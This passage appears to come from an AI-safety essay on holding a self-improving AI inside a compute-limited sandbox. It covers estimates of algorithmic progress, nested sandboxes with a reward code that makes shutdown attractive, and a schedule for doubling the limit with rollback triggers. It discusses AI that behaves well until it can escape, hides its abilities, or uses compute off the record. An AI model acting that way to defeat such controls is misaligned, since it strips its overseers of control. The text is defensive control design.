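At the 16-fold rate, 10^12 FLOP/s two years from now would achieve as much as 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s does today, which is close to the peak speed of an A100.

All four rates measure how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls. The compute needed to run one may fall more slowly. If a sixfold yearly saving in training compute comes equally from smaller models and from less training text, model size and the compute per token each fall by a factor of about 2.4 a year. After two years, a fixed limit on the compute used to run a model would then allow what takes about 6 times as much compute today, rather than 36 times.

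The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of about 2-fold to 6-fold, also based on research from 2024.

The 6-fold figure is Ho and colleagues' central estimate from 2025. They compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA to estimate how much ability rises with training compute when the methods stay the same. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. The estimate depends heavily on which generation they use. The first gives a 5-fold rate, the second 4-fold and the third 20-fold, and the full uncertainty range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

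MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each level of ability, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level, and measures how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

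These sources disagree partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure leaves out post-training, which has produced large gains since 2023. MIRI's figures describe how quickly others catch up with an ability that already exists. Catching up is easier than reaching the ability for the first time, since a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a limit meant to keep people from reproducing a known dangerous ability, but it is probably much too high as an estimate of how fast an AI would progress with no stronger model to learn from.

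In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. Such errors would distort any rate calculated from those estimates.

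Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example of how much a model can improve after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text at the end of pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Under a limit on pretraining alone, the three models would have counted as the same.

### Gains from outside and gains from inside

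An industry-wide rate of improvement applies to a sandbox only if an operator brings in the industry's improvements by installing a newer model, a better scaffold or a faster version of the software that runs them. If nothing enters the sandbox, the AI can do more within the same ceiling only through what it discovers itself.

There are good reasons to expect that to be slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the paper on Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments, cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but estimates that the same decade's innovations could bring only a 20-fold gain in very small training runs of 10^16 FLOP. The smaller gain is about 35% a year, compared with 2.7-fold a year for the larger one, and is less than hardware improved over the same period. At the scale of training in 2023, 72% of the measured gain (in logarithmic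 terms) came from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, which an AI that already runs on a Transformer can't do again.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of scale. Using only some of a model's weights for each token might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in one of 10^25. Davidson thinks this only slightly weakens the case for an explosion at a large company, which probably measures its progress at close to the scale it uses. A sandbox with 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP a month is far below the scale of either training run.

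An AI also needs compute to find out which of its ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *C* is the compute available for experiments. With the same labour and a thousandth of the compute, progress would be about 22 times slower. In a sandbox, the AI's labour and its experiments share one compute allowance, and if both labour and experiment compute fall a thousandfold, progress would be a thousand times slower.

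The operator can measure the two sources of improvement separately by keeping a copy of the original software. Suppose the original system needs 40,000 tokens per task to solve 36% of a set of programming tasks. The operator then installs software that halves the computation per token, and later finds that the AI, using its own notes, gets the same score with 20,000 tokens per task. The system can now attempt four times as many of these tasks under the same compute ceiling, with a factor of two from the new software and a factor of two from the AI's own improvement.

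Cutting the limit from 10^12 to 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s would restore the original pace of programming. But the notes don't help with conversation, which would slow to 3.5 tokens per second instead of the original seven. In this case it would be better to delete the notes and only halve the limit, which would return both activities to their original speeds.

### Why a large increase is riskier than small steps

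An operator may eventually want to raise a limit, for example to observe longer plans. The danger is the hardware overhang, the computing power that the limit leaves unused. An A100 held to 10^12 FLOP/s has about a 300-fold overhang inside the sandbox, while a machine with no GPU may have almost none.

Suppose an operator raises the limit from 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s in one step. The imaginary model can then process 7,000 tokens per second, or 25 million in the first hour, about as many as it takes to test a new version of SICA. If the operator doubled the limit instead, the model would process about 50,000 tokens in that hour, and people would have time to look at the results.

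A large increase in compute also multiplies any efficiency the AI has already gained. If it has learned to do four times as much with each operation, a thousandfold increase lets it do 4,000 times as much as the original system could. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and any of them could make a previously impossible task possible. An operator who has tested the AI only at 10^12 FLOP/s has to guess its abilities across all ten.

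Raising the limits in small steps helps only if the AI shows what it can do at each step. This gives little protection against an AI that deliberately behaves well until it has enough compute to escape.

### A second sandbox around the first

One proposal for that problem is to put the sandbox inside another one and make it very easy for an AI that reaches the outer sandbox to shut itself down. The outer sandbox could allow 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s when the inner one allows 10^12. An AI that broke through the first limit would only double its computing speed, and the operator would learn that it had tried.

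Turchin describes both parts of this idea separately. If an AI runs inside two or three nested simulations, each more realistic than the last, it can't be sure it has reached the real world when it breaks out of one, so it might keep behaving well in case someone is still watching. To make shutdown attractive, the designers could give the AI a hidden code that provides the greatest reward it can receive. After finding the code, the AI would have nothing left to gain and would stop. An AI built this way would help its operators switch it off.

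Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that such an AI might first create other programs to protect it while it enjoyed its reward, or behave badly on purpose so that people would use the code. Uncertainty about being in a simulation also won't restrain an AI that sees nothing wrong with what it is doing. And training a language model with rewards doesn't necessarily make it pursue them, so the code might not affect its behaviour.

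The shutdown could still serve as a test. An AI that reaches the outer sandbox and stops, or reports the fault, has behaved better than one that starts using the extra compute. Its behaviour is weak evidence if it suspects a trap, but the outer limit holds either way, provided the two sandboxes don't share a flaw. If both ran the same software, one mistake in it would be enough to defeat both.

### A schedule for raising the limit

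The following schedule doubles the compute limit at each step. It continues the example from the previous section, in which a model solved 44% of 100 tasks using up to 80,000 tokens per task and gained about eight percentage points each time the token budget doubled.

| Step | FLOP/s | Tokens per second | Tokens per task | Forecast score | Go back if the score is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
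| Start | 10^12 | 7 | 80,000 | 44% (measured) | |
| 1 | 2 × 10^12 | 14 | 160,000 | 52% | 68% |
| 2 | 4 × 10^12 | 28 | 320,000 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 8 × 10^12 | 56 | 640,000 | 68% | 87% |

At each step, the operator repeats the acceptance tests with the new quotas and then gives the AI 100 new tasks of the same difficulty. Speed and tokens per task double together, so the test always takes at most 13 days. Another two weeks of ordinary observation brings each step to about four weeks. Three steps take 12 weeks, and the ten doublings to 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 40 weeks.

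The operator should set all the forecasts before the first increase. Otherwise, an AI that slightly beat each forecast would raise the next one, and its improvement would never look unusual. Each threshold is two standard errors above the forecast, where the standard error includes the uncertainty in both the forecast and the new score. A score far below the forecast is also a reason to wait, because the AI may be hiding its abilities.

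These thresholds are loose. At the first step, the margin of 16 points corresponds to two doublings, so the AI could become almost four times as efficient with its tokens before its expected score reached the threshold. Using 1,000 tasks for the original measurement and for each test would cut the margin to about five points. Each test would then take more than four months at the sandbox's speed, so the operator would need a faster machine that is isolated just as carefully.

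The people monitoring the AI also have to keep up with what it writes. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can almost follow an AI that writes seven tokens per second. At the third step, following it would take ten people reading at all hours, or software that picks out what they should read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a similar condition for AI companies. As Kaplan describes it, they would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

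The operator should go back a step if any of the following happens:

- The AI's score exceeds the threshold.
- An acceptance test fails, or the power meter shows more use than the quotas allow.
- Someone finds that a program from the sandbox has used compute elsewhere without a record.
- The reviewers fall more than a day behind.

To reverse an increase in a limit, the operator has to restore the AI's files from before the increase as well as the old limit. A better scaffold that took the AI a month to develop at 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s will still work at 4 × 10^12, and the AI can still use any advice it left in its notes. Before each increase, the operator has to copy everything the AI can write to and store the copy where the AI can't access it.
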